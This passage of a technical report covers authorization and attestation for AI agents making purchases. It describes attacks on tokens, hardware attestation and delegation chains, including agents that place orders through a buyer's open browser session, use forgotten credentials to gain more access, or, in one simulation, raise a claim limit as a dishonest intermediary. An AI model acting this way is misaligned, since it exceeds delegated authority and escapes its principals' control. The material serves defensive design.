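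*Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), a successor to the withdrawn draft, still sends evidence early but can also attest again later. Sardar and colleagues object that its early binding lacks a shared secret, and that if the later step does prevent relays, the early one only adds complexity. The draft changed again on 20 September, after that critique. The main alternative, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), attests after the handshake. Sardar therefore has a stake in the outcome, though Sheffer is an author of both proposals.

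SEAT had not chosen between them by late October 2026. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed one adopted document, on goals and use cases, and no adopted protocol. At the group's March meeting, 19 of the 26 people who answered a poll had not read the latest version of the early attestation draft, according to IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* notes.

The adopted document began as a draft by Mihalcea (2026), *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*. The draft also covers diversion attacks, in which the client reaches a genuine TEE on the wrong machine. For example, an attacker could run an exact copy of the payment server on their own hardware. To rule this out, Mihalcea wants the evidence to include an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigned to the machine.

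### Tokens that are useless when copied

Even on a sound connection, the agent needs a token that a thief can't reuse. OAuth's main form of proof of possession is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023. For the laptop purchase it would work like this:

1. The main agent generates a key pair and uses it to sign its token request.
2. The authorization server issues an access token containing a hash of the agent's public key.
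3. For each call to the payment server, the agent signs a short proof containing the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token.
4. The payment server checks the proof's signature and confirms that the key matches the hash in the token.

A thief with only the token fails at step 4, but one who can briefly run code on the agent's machine could sign proofs in advance with future timestamps. The payment server may therefore also require its own nonce. The proof does not cover the request body, which contains the amount and the payee, so DPoP would not reveal that a gateway between the agent and the payment server had changed 50 euros to 5,000.

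Attestation-based client authentication, a specification from the IETF's OAuth group, adds a check on which program holds the key. A service run by the software's maker examines a running copy of the client and signs a short statement to vouch for that copy's key. The client presents the statement to the authorization server along with proof that it holds the key. The specification leaves the examination to the maker, so the statement may rest on hardware evidence or on something much weaker. An authorization server that requires hardware evidence therefore has to know how the maker examines the client.

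Workload identities can depend on attestation more directly. In the MITRE design, a SPIFFE server issues or renews an agent's identity only if the agent's machine passed its latest attestation check. After a failure, the operator revokes the current credential or lets it expire. The standard checks in SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, don't meet this requirement because they use platform metadata and scheduling information instead of hardware evidence. Spina and colleagues recommend tying identities to attestation in this way for services inside one deployment. An outside client still needs evidence tied to its own connection.

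### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales websites. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, and the tokens gave the attackers the same access that Drift had. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the thefts to between 8 and 18 August and said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the stolen records for further credentials, such as passwords and AWS keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

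Salesloft, citing an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, said the intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June. The intruder later reached Drift's AWS environment and obtained the tokens there. Because customers had already approved Drift, the intruder did not need to get past a password or login prompt at Salesforce.

DPoP would have helped only if Drift had kept its private keys where the intruder couldn't copy them and Salesforce had rejected tokens without a valid proof. The intruder would probably have stolen any keys stored next to the tokens. If the keys had been locked in hardware, the intruder would have had to send every request through Drift's own systems, which would have been slower and easier to notice. The intruder would also have lost access once Salesloft shut them out of those systems.

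Attestation-based client authentication could have stopped the attackers from renewing tokens on their own machines. Access tokens they already held would have worked until they expired, unless those were also tied to a key.

Attestation-gated SPIFFE identities could not have replaced the tokens, since Salesforce relied on OAuth. But Salesloft could have used these identities to protect its token store, releasing tokens only to an attested copy of Drift. That would have blocked an intruder who had a cloud login but did not control the approved program. However, if someone had used the GitHub access to change the approved code unnoticed, the altered program could have passed attestation.

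Tying evidence to TLS would have made no difference, because the attackers never impersonated a server. The most useful combination was probably short-lived tokens and a key that couldn't leave hardware.

### Checking a machine while it runs

Instead of relying on boot measurements alone, MITRE's framework repeats the check throughout the machine's life, with a suggested default of once a minute for runtime evidence. It divides the evidence into three layers, the last of which has two parts:

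| Layer | What it examines | Evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE and its firmware | The chip's signed report, boot measurements, firmware versions | Unknown flaws in the chip, physical attacks |
| Image | The software loaded into the TEE | Hashes and signatures of containers, a log of programs loaded at boot | Scripts fetched or generated while running |
| Runtime, kernel | Changes to the operating system's core since boot | Hashes of important kernel tables, a list of loaded modules | Some hooks that redirect functions without changing the tables |
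| Runtime, application | The program's behavior | New processes, network connections, system calls | Harmful actions that fit the expected pattern |

Each layer passes or fails separately, and the machine fails if any layer does. Unusual application behavior can trigger an alert instead of a failure, so operators can refine the expected pattern before enforcing it. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed machine rather than repairing it in place.

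The framework lets an operator hash the system prompt and safety rules and register the data sources an agent may search. For model weights, which can exceed 100 gigabytes, it skips the hash at boot and relies on encryption that detects tampering when the machine decrypts them. The framework does not cover prompt injection, and the supplier's hidden line would not start a new process or open an unusual connection that the runtime layer could detect. Monitoring how an agent uses its tools is a separate problem.

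The appraiser, the component that compares evidence with expected values, runs inside the TEE or at a more privileged level of the same virtual machine, so only a signed verdict leaves the machine. In the earlier exchange, the payment server forwarded raw evidence to a verifier elsewhere. Repeating that every minute would be impractical because a kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory. Sending the raw evidence would also expose details of the customer's software.

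The drawback is that the appraiser runs on the machine it appraises. If it shares a kernel with the agent, an attacker who takes over the kernel can presumably take over the appraiser too. Running the appraiser at a higher privilege level, as in Omega's design, protects it better. Spina and colleagues warn that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority", and recommend adding a hash of the appraiser's policy to the image evidence.

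### Replays and the lying publisher

Another component, the publisher, sends the verdicts to the organization that relies on them. Every message has a signature, a timestamp and a number that only goes up, so the recipient can reject messages that are old or out of order. A recipient who asks for the current status can include a nonce. After a reboot, the numbering restarts and the machine must complete a full attestation before anyone trusts it.

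If a machine stops sending evidence, the publisher waits for two check intervals and then reports a failure. A compromised publisher could suppress that report or keep reporting that everything is fine. Spina and colleagues call this the "lying publisher" problem and offer three defenses. First, the publisher forwards verdicts signed inside the TEE, which it can't forge. Second, the recipient treats silence as a failure. Third, the verdicts are recorded in a public log that nobody can edit, so a mismatch reveals a false report.

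The first defense works only if the recipient checks the signature from the TEE. In the same framework, the publisher also signs each status message with its own key, so a recipient who checked only that signature would accept a false pass. The log has a similar weakness, because the draft doesn't specify which component writes to it. If the publisher does, it could put the same false result in both the log and the status message, and there would be no mismatch to detect.

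The framework has no published measurements of speed or detection rates. Its open-source reference implementation and attestation between agents are both planned as future work.

### How long a compromised agent keeps its credential

Suppose the main agent's machine passes a check at 12:00 and an attacker compromises it moments later. Checks run every five minutes, and credentials last an hour. Just before 12:05, the agent renews its credential, which it can still do because the machine passed its last check. The 12:05 check detects the compromise and blocks further renewals, but the new credential remains valid until 13:05, so the attacker has a valid credential for up to 65 minutes.

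If nobody revokes the credential early, the longest exposure $W$ is the check interval $\Delta$ plus the credential's lifetime $L$:

$$W = \Delta + L$$

An attacker can extend the exposure slightly by stopping the machine from responding instead of letting it fail a check. The publisher waits two intervals before reporting a failure, so the exposure becomes $2\Delta + L$, or 70 minutes. If the agent exchanges its identity for an OAuth token just before the identity expires, the exposure also includes the token's lifetime.

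Spina and colleagues recommend that a credential last no longer than two to three check intervals. With five-minute checks, that means 10 to 15 minutes instead of an hour:

| Check interval | Credential lifetime | Longest exposure | Within the recommended ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | No |
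| 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 80 minutes | Yes |

As the last row shows, an operator can comply with the recommendation by checking less often, which lengthens the exposure. A limit on total exposure would be safer than a ratio.

Recipients can shorten the exposure by acting on a failed verdict immediately. If the payment server subscribes to the verdicts and stops accepting the agent's credential when a check fails, the attacker has about five minutes. It is harder to withdraw authority that the agent has already passed to other agents.

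For a payment, it may be better to check the agent immediately beforehand. Mihalcea's document describes an agent that must present fresh evidence, tied to its existing connection, before it starts a payment or runs a privileged command. The evidence would cover its current permissions and enabled capabilities, which can change without a new software image. MITRE's framework also allows checks on demand. Neither approach can remove the gap between the check and the action, and all the times above assume that a check detects the compromise. If none does, a compromised agent can keep renewing its credential indefinitely.

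### When the evidence itself is forged

Every measure so far depends on the assumption that only a genuine chip can produce a signed report, and that it does so only for software it is actually running. Researchers with physical access to servers broke that assumption several times in 2025.

The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks affected AMD SEV-SNP and Intel's server version of SGX on machines with older DDR4 memory. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the AMD processor attested a virtual machine with a backdoor as genuine. Machines with DDR5 memory, and Intel TDX, did not seem vulnerable.

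TEE.fail extended the problem to DDR5 memory in October. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted the keys that sign SGX and TDX evidence. Intel's attestation had rated the machines they attacked as fully up to date. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker with such a key can fake a successful attestation for code running outside any TEE. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing for graphics processors.

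This is worse than a break-in at one server because the attacker can buy a machine, extract its key at leisure, and sign a report with any measurements, nonce and TLS key hash. A verifier that checks only the manufacturer's signature would accept that report as coming from the payment server, even though nobody had touched that server. Spina and colleagues list the chip makers' signing keys, including Intel's, as "not extractable", although TEE.fail had already disproved this for Intel. Their framework leaves defense against physical attacks to the cloud provider.

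The chip makers take a similar view. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also maintained that such attacks fall outside what its products protect against. Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has an entry in the public vulnerability catalog. Sardar and colleagues compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing, but the comparison is biased against attested TLS because the physical attacks have no score.

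Until new hardware arrives, the practical defense is to check who has custody of the chip. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organization signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it keeps in a guarded building. A verifier matches this certificate against the identifier in the attestation evidence. A key that an attacker extracts from their own server no longer works, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's chip, which the organization has not certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel TDX.

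AMD and Intel have partial equivalents. AMD can issue a signing key tied to a particular cloud provider, and Intel lets a machine's owner sign a certificate of ownership. Each covers only its own maker's chips, while Sakurai's prototype supports both makers' chips and, in emulation, Arm's design. None of these approaches protects against someone with physical access to the organization's own machines.

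Physical security at a data center doesn't protect customers if the cloud operator is the attacker. Fabricked, an attack on AMD SEV-SNP presented in a USENIX Security 2026 paper, lets a malicious cloud host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time, with no physical access and no code running inside the victim's machine. If a firmware update can fix such a flaw, verifiers can refuse machines that lack the update. They can't do this for the physical attacks, so customers have to rely on the cloud provider's guards and staff. MITRE's framework leaves each relying party to decide how far to trust the provider.

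## Passing authority from agent to agent

Even if every machine in the laptop purchase is genuine and runs the right software, the payment server still has to decide whether the agent calling it may spend the buyer's money. This gets harder when the main agent hands the buying to an ordering agent, which deals with the supplier and then calls the payment server. The ordering agent has had no contact with the buyer, so its authority has to come through the main agent, and that agent should pass on less authority than it has.

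### Token exchange, field by field

The usual way to do this is token exchange, which the IETF published in January 2020 as RFC 8693. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define nine fields for the request that an agent sends to the authorization server. The main agent could fill them in like this:

| Field | Required? | Value in the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
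| `subject_token` | Yes | The main agent's access token, which identifies the buyer |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | "Access token" |
| `actor_token` | No | A token that identifies the ordering agent |
| `actor_token_type` | Only with an actor token | "JWT", a common format for signed tokens |
| `resource` | No | The payment server's address |
| `audience` | No | The payment server's name, as an alternative to the address |
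| `scope` | No | "payments:create" |
| `requested_token_type` | No | "Access token" |

The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy, and returns a new token with its type and usually its lifetime. If it granted different scopes from the ones requested, it must list them. It normally leaves out a refresh token, so the ordering agent can't keep renewing its access. The main agent passes the new token on and keeps its own, broader one. Decoded, the new token might contain:

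```json
{
  "sub": "buyer",
  "aud": "payment-server",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "main-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the party the agents act for. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the agent before that. Under RFC 8693, the earlier actors are listed for information only. A service that follows the standard bases its decision on the top-level fields and the current actor, so it would ignore a distrusted agent further back in the delegation chain.

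The `act` field also separates delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the ordering agent keeps its own identity, and the payment server can see that it represents the buyer. In impersonation, the token identifies only the buyer, and the payment server can't distinguish the agent from the buyer within the rights that the token covers. Jones and colleagues allow both and leave the choice to the authorization server. Impersonation is easier to add to older services, which only have to recognize a user, but the payment server's log would then record the agent's order as the buyer's.

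A token requested for several services at once can grant more permissions than anyone intended. If the main agent asks for the scopes "read prices" and "create payments" at both a price service and the payment server, the resulting token covers every combination of scope and service, giving the agent four permissions when it needs only two.

A larger problem is that the payment server receives only the result of the exchange. The authorization server may have a policy against widening authority, but the new token contains no proof that its scope is narrower than the old token's. "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.) places the security properties of tokens out of scope, so two compliant servers can handle the same delegation chain differently.

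Two drafts try to fill in the missing rules. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for preserving and validating the list of actors, including some that disclose only part of it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of OAuth token. Both would make it clearer who took part in a chain, which is separate from how much authority each actor had.

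### Tokens that the holder can narrow alone

Each token exchange requires a request to the authorization server. Some other formats let an agent narrow a token by itself, offline.

Researchers at Google introduced one such format, the macaroon, in 2014. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, that must all hold. Its security comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret root key $K$ and the token's identifier, and each caveat $c_i$ then produces a new code from the previous one:

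$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathit{id}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The token contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last code, $s_n$. Suppose the buyer's company issues a macaroon with the caveats "at most 50,000 euros" and "approved suppliers only". The main agent uses the last code as a key to add "expires at 17:00" and sends the result to the ordering agent. To remove that caveat, the ordering agent would need the previous code, which its token doesn't contain. It could add "at most 100,000 euros", but this would have no effect because the 50,000-euro caveat must still hold.

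A service checks a macaroon by recomputing its codes from the secret key $K$. This is fine when the issuer and the service belong to the same company, but a payment server in another company would also need $K$, which would let it create new macaroons in the buyer's name.

Biscuits, a later format, solve this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which contains a fresh public key. The token also includes the matching private key, which the holder uses to sign another block containing more restrictions and another fresh public key. The holder then passes on the token with only the newest private key. The payment server can verify the whole sequence with the issuer's public key, which isn't secret. Each step makes the token longer and adds another signature to check.

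These formats prove that authority only narrowed, but they don't normally prove who narrowed it. The fresh keys in a Biscuit don't belong to anyone in particular, and an agent can write another agent's name in a caveat as easily as its own. Token exchange lists the agents but doesn't prove that authority narrowed. Macaroons and Biscuits are bearer tokens unless the issuer adds a condition that ties them to a key.

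Researchers are now adapting these ideas to language-model agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) describes AIP, which uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific calls. CAPMAS selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then issues them as macaroons. The survey compares such systems by what they control and assume, so it doesn't show how fast they run or how many bad requests they stop.

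In CAPMAS, the macaroon reliably prevents later agents from widening the permissions, but the choice of permissions deserves less trust because it may depend on a model. If the model mistakenly gives the ordering agent access to payroll, every later token can correctly narrow the permissions and still allow that access.

Restrictions can also disappear before any token exists. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that allows the agent to send any mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and has no basis for blocking a message to Bob. A coarse scope such as "payments:create" omits the buyer's terms in the same way, and narrowing the scope later does not restore them.

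### Transaction tokens

An access token from outside is a risk inside a company too. If the payment server forwards the ordering agent's token to its fraud checker and its ledger, each of those services could reuse it for something else. Transaction tokens replace it at the entrance:

1. The payment server receives the ordering agent's access token.
2. It sends the token to the company's transaction token service.
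3. This service validates the token and issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the buyer and fixes certain details of the call.
4. The fraud checker and the ledger use the new token to authorize their part of the work.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends this to call chains that include agents. The `sub` field identifies the principal and `act` identifies the agent that obtained the original access token, and neither changes during the transaction. A third field, `agentic_ctx`, records the number of hops and the originating and current agents. The token service issues a replacement token with an updated `agentic_ctx` each time the work passes to another agent. When an agent acts on its own initiative, `sub` usually identifies the agent and `act` is absent.

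The first version of *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2025) had new fields called "actor" and "principal". Reusing `act` and `sub` avoids duplicate fields but could cause another confusion. In a chain built with RFC 8693, the outer `act` identifies the agent acting now, whereas in Raut's design it continues to identify the first agent. A service that reads one kind of token by the other's rules would attribute the request to the wrong agent.

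Every trust domain (a group of systems under one security policy) must have exactly one logical transaction token service. All narrowing therefore goes through a single issuer that the company's own services already trust. This suits the payment company's internal systems, but it doesn't help the payment server evaluate a chain that began at the buyer's company.

### Requirements for a chain between organizations

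The most complete list of requirements for such a chain is in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an August draft for WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity. Reece sets out ten requirements, six of which concern how authority passes along the chain, and deliberately proposes no mechanism.

A relying party must be able to verify from the token alone that no agent passed on more authority than it received. It must also be able to decide without contacting the originating organization during the request. Such a call would slow every action, make the payment server depend on the buyer's company being online, and reveal to that company when and where its agent is working.

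The presenting agent must then prove that it holds the right key, which is the problem DPoP addresses. The chain must also identify the principal in a way that intermediate agents can't alter.

A further requirement is that permission depends on both the agent and the principal. If $A$ is the set of actions that the agent's token allows and $E$ is the set that the principal is entitled to take, the service should allow only actions in both:

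$$\text{allowed} = A \cap E$$

Suppose a buyer in the Lyon office uses an agent to make payments and may charge only that office's account. If the payment server checks only the agent's permission to create payments, an attacker could get the agent to charge the Berlin office. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. If the agent inherits all the buyer's permissions, it can charge only Lyon, but anyone who compromises it also gets the buyer's access to contracts and invoices. Limiting the agent to the intersection of its own permissions and the buyer's avoids both problems, but the payment server then needs reliable information about what the buyer may do.

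The last of Reece's six requirements is that a relying party can check revocation offline, using information no older than a set limit. Four of the others cover first contact between organizations, audit records, compatibility with existing formats and human approval of individual actions.

Measured against these requirements, the existing formats have different gaps:

| Requirement | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit | Transaction token |
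|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable narrowing | No, depends on the server's policy | Yes, with the secret root key | Yes, with the issuer's public key | No, depends on the token service's policy |
| No call to the issuer | Yes, if the token is signed | Only if the service has the root key | Yes | Yes, within one trust domain |
| Proof of possession | Optional, for example with DPoP | Not by default | Not by default | Not by default; a short lifetime limits reuse |
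| Unchangeable principal | On the server's word | Yes, if the issuer wrote it into the token | Yes, if the issuer wrote it into the token | On the token service's word |
| Permission from both agent and principal | Left to the service | Left to the service | Left to the service | Left to the service |
| Revocation | Expiry; anything more is optional | Expiry, or a list of revoked tokens | Expiry, or a list of revoked blocks | Short expiry |

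Biscuits come closest to meeting the combined need, probably because their designers intended strangers to be able to check them offline. They would still need proof of possession and a reliable way to identify each agent. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism meets the combined need. The draft is one consultant's submission and its requirements are debatable, but *AI Identity* independently reached a similar view of OAuth, finding that it handles a single delegation well but lacks support for longer chains.

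### Why offline checks delay revocation

Suppose the buyer cancels the purchase at 14:00 and the company revokes the main agent's authority. If the payment server checks every payment with the company, it will refuse the agent's next one. If it works offline, it relies on the last list of revoked tokens it downloaded. The company signs the list to prevent forgery, but the server could still accept the agent's token if it downloaded the list before the revocation.

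Let $p$ be the time the company takes to publish a revocation and $s$ the age at which the payment server stops trusting its list. The longest time that a revoked token can still work is:

$$E_{\max} = p + s$$

If publishing takes one minute and the server downloads a new list every five minutes, the total delay is normally at most six minutes. An attacker who blocks the downloads can extend it to 16 minutes, because the server accepts a list until it is 15 minutes old.

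Reece requires the server to refuse requests when its list is too old. With these settings, the payment server would start refusing valid payments 10 to 15 minutes after the company's list became unavailable. Cutting the age limit to one minute would stop a revoked agent sooner, but a one-minute outage at the company could then halt every purchase. With an age limit of zero, the server would have to check every payment online.

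A payment server can set different limits on the list's age for different requests. It could check a price inquiry offline against a 15-minute-old list, but ask the company directly before paying 49,960 euros, because a mistake there would be expensive.

In a delegation chain, revoking one agent's token may not revoke the authority that agent has already passed on. Under RFC 8693, token exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the main agent's token doesn't automatically revoke the ordering agent's. The RFC leaves it to each implementation to pass the revocation along. A Biscuit token contains the earlier blocks in its chain, so a service that finds the first block on its revocation list can reject every token derived from it.

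Revoking everything downstream can be too much if, for example, the price-comparison agent works for both the purchasing and travel departments. In VERA, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang describe, an organization revokes one link in a graph of delegations, and an agent keeps its access as long as another independent path to it remains valid. The travel department could keep using the agent after purchasing dropped it.

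Revocation also becomes less effective as an action progresses. Revoking the ordering agent's authority before it submits the order prevents the purchase. Once the supplier has the order, it can be cancelled only if the supplier agrees. If the order included a confidential list of employees and delivery addresses, revocation can't undo that disclosure.

### Two agents with one budget

Suppose there are two approved suppliers, and the main agent sends a separate ordering agent to each. It gives each agent a token with a limit of 50,000 euros, the same as its own. Neither token exceeds the one it came from, so both pass the check for narrowing. Each agent then orders 40 laptops at 1,249 euros apiece, so the buyer gets 80 laptops and a bill for 99,920 euros.

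Attenuation compares each grant with the one before it, but a budget applies to the sum. If $B$ is the original limit and $b_i$ is the limit given to agent $i$, then:

$$b_i \le B \ \text{ for every } i \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad \sum_i b_i \le B$$

Together, $n$ agents can spend up to $nB$. If the payment server only compares each payment with the limit, even one agent can overspend by making two payments of 49,960 euros with the same token. None of Reece's ten requirements covers total spending across several agents.

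The main agent could split the budget and give each ordering agent 25,000 euros. The agents then don't have to coordinate, although the payment server must still add up the spending on each token. But neither agent could buy all 40 laptops, even if one supplier had all of them and the other had none. The payment server also can't verify the split, because a token with a 25,000-euro limit doesn't show how many others like it exist, and the main agent can make any number of them offline if they are macaroons or Biscuits.

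A shared budget therefore needs a shared record. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with an agent that may buy only one item and hands the job to two others. Their solution is to reserve part of the limit before each purchase. Applied to the laptops, it would work like this:

1. The first ordering agent requests a payment of 30,000 euros. The record shows 50,000 available and reserves 30,000.
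2. The second agent also requests 30,000 euros. Only 20,000 remain, so the payment server refuses.
3. If the first payment succeeds, the reservation becomes spending. If it definitely fails, the money becomes available again.
4. If the first payment times out, the reservation stays in place until someone establishes what happened.

Checking the balance and reserving the money must be one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could read a balance of 50,000 euros before either reserved anything, and both payments would go through. Bounded Agents, another system in the survey, tracks budgets and past actions to reject forbidden combinations, and its guarantee also assumes that it decides on requests one at a time.

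Timeouts cause more trouble with agents than with ordinary software. After a timeout, an ordinary program resends the request with the same identifier, so the payment server can detect the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the 30,000-euro order into two or trying another payment tool. The new requests have new identifiers, so the payment server would treat them as new purchases.

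The shared record also conflicts with offline checks. If every payment goes through one payment server, that server can keep the record itself without contacting the buyer's company. But if the agents use two payment providers, one has to check a record elsewhere before each payment, which brings back the delay and the dependence on someone else's server. The company could assign each provider a fixed share in advance, but then unused money can end up with the wrong provider, as it did with the wrong agent. A budget that several organizations enforce cannot have a flexible limit, a strict total and fully offline checks at once.

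### When the agent uses the principal's own login

All of this assumes the agent has to use its token. Suppose the main agent runs on the buyer's laptop, where the browser is still logged in to a supplier's website. The agent's token allows 50,000 euros, but the buyer's account allows 200,000. The agent can place an order through the browser session without anyone checking its token.

Ambient authority is permission that a program has simply because of where it runs, including saved passwords, open sessions and keys in configuration files. Reece distinguishes it from the misuse of a valid grant. An agent that buys the wrong laptops within its limit has misused its authority, while an agent that orders through the browser has bypassed the delegation. A system could meet all ten requirements and still not prevent this bypass, because the requirements apply only to the authority that an agent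 presents.

*AI Identity* cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest let them inherit human credentials. An API key is a fixed secret that gives access to a service, usually without identifying who is using it. A delegation chain can't begin properly in organizations that rely on shared keys or inherited credentials, because the agent has no identity of its own to receive authority.

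The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up these practices in 2026. In February its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked industry how to identify agents and how agents differ from other software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, draws on the replies and argues that developers are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords with agents and giving them permanent keys.

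Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived, cover only what the task needs, and work only at the intended service. They consider existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE a good starting point, and mention transaction tokens as a way to narrow authority along a delegation chain. For an agent on a user's own computer, they recommend a restricted environment, because an agent that acts through the user's account can impersonate the user and access everything the user can.

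An agent with strictly limited permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Removing the credentials from the agent's reach is therefore safer than telling it not to use them. Asking the user to approve each new access is a weak substitute, since people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading.

NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse on 15 September. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October as the second post in NIST's series. The August post describes practices that organizations can adopt now, but it doesn't resolve how a service in one company should verify a long delegation chain from another.

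Some research systems keep credentials away from the agent. In MiniScope, an intermediary makes requests for the agent without revealing any reusable credential. SUDP also ties the user's approval to a description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. Zhou and Zhang note that such designs depend on the agent going through the intermediary, so an open browser session on the same machine would defeat them.

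The supplier's website could help by refusing orders that an agent places through a person's login, but it would first have to recognize those orders. This is hard because they come from the buyer's computer and use the buyer's session. NIST considers the problem especially difficult for consumer services, which have little or no control over the agents their customers use.

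## Adding attestation to every step of a delegation chain

Suppose the payment server receives valid tokens showing that the buyer authorized the main agent and the main agent authorized the ordering agent. The ordering agent also presents fresh attestation evidence for its own machine. The payment server still has no evidence about the machine that ran the main agent. An attacker who controlled that machine could have given the ordering agent any instructions within the main agent's authority, and the tokens and attestation evidence would look the same.

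The ordering agent may have verified the main agent before accepting the job. The payment server would then have to decide whether to rely on a check it didn't make.

### When trust passes along a chain

Forough and colleagues call this problem compound attestation. For example, a buyer's main agent has verified an ordering agent, which has verified a payment server. The buyer trusts the main agent and wants to know whether to trust the payment server, which handles the money. Current attestation frameworks mostly cover one verifier and one machine, so they don't resolve this. The payment server has the same problem in reverse, because it can verify the ordering agent directly but not the main agent behind it.

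B's check may not meet A's standards. Suppose the buyer's company rejects an older version of the payment software because it leaked order details, but the ordering agent (B) still has that version on its list of expected values. A payment server running that version passes B's check, and the main agent (A) learns only that the server is "verified".

The check may also be out of date. If the ordering agent verified the payment server at 9:00 and the main agent verified the ordering agent at 13:59, then at 14:00 the main agent's information about the payment server is five hours old.

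Finally, B may be entitled to act but not to vouch for others. Web certificates make this distinction explicit. An online shop's certificate proves the shop's name but doesn't let the shop issue certificates for other sites. A token for spending 50,000 euros usually has no field for the right to vouch, so it doesn't show whether the ordering agent may certify other companies' machines.

A can trust C through B if A knows how B checks C. When B's measurement covers its verification code and its list of accepted values, A can compare that list with its own. B's signed result must include C's identity, the time of the check and the version of the list. The check should run in ordinary code rather than in a language model, because hostile text could cause a model to accept a bad report.

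*Transitive Attestation for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which the right to vouch is explicit. The hardware attests a local identity service, such as SPIRE's, running in a TEE. That service then vouches for the programs on the same machine. This extends trust from the chip to a program, but not from one agent to another. The paper leaves the record of who called whom to a separate draft and treats the integrity of the identity service as out of scope.

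### Sending all the evidence to the final service

The most direct solution is for every agent to attach its own evidence, so that the payment server can have all of it appraised under its own policy without trusting any intermediary's judgment. A dishonest intermediary can't forge another agent's evidence, but it can remove that evidence, so the payment server has to refuse incomplete chains. It also needs a way to detect when someone has removed an agent together with its evidence.

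The payment server's verifier must support every evidence format in the chain, and the evidence it receives reveals what software each company runs. Verification also adds delay. Sakurai's measurements imply about 14 milliseconds for an ordinary Intel TDX check and about 120 for an Intel SGX check that uses Microsoft's remote verifier. Checking three agents one after another would take roughly 40 to 370 milliseconds, although a verifier could check them in parallel.

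### Checking and re-signing at each hop

Alternatively, each agent or its token service can check the previous agent and sign a new statement. The final service then has less to verify and may learn much less about the chain. The actor-chain draft by Prasad and colleagues offers three levels of disclosure: all the agents, a selected subset, or only the current one. A service that sees only the current agent can't base a decision on the earlier agents.

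The draft's "declared" profiles rely on the authorization server's account of the chain. In its "verified" profiles, each agent also signs a proof of its own step, and a running cryptographic commitment links the steps. These proofs show which agents took part, but they contain no hardware measurements.

Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between full evidence and a signature alone. A workload identity token includes a summary of the machine's measurements and a reference to the full evidence. Most services would read only the summary, which takes less than a millisecond, and fetch the full evidence for high-risk requests.

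*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) simulates an insurance claim to show what one dishonest intermediary can do. The claim passes from a client through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each agent signs its requests with its own key. A separate record of the authorization travels along the chain, protected by an HMAC key that the agents share.

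The hospital's agent raised the maximum claim from 120 to 9,000 euros, recomputed the HMAC with the shared key and signed the request as usual. The request passed every check at the insurer. The HMAC showed that someone with the key had written the record, but not that the patient's agent had.

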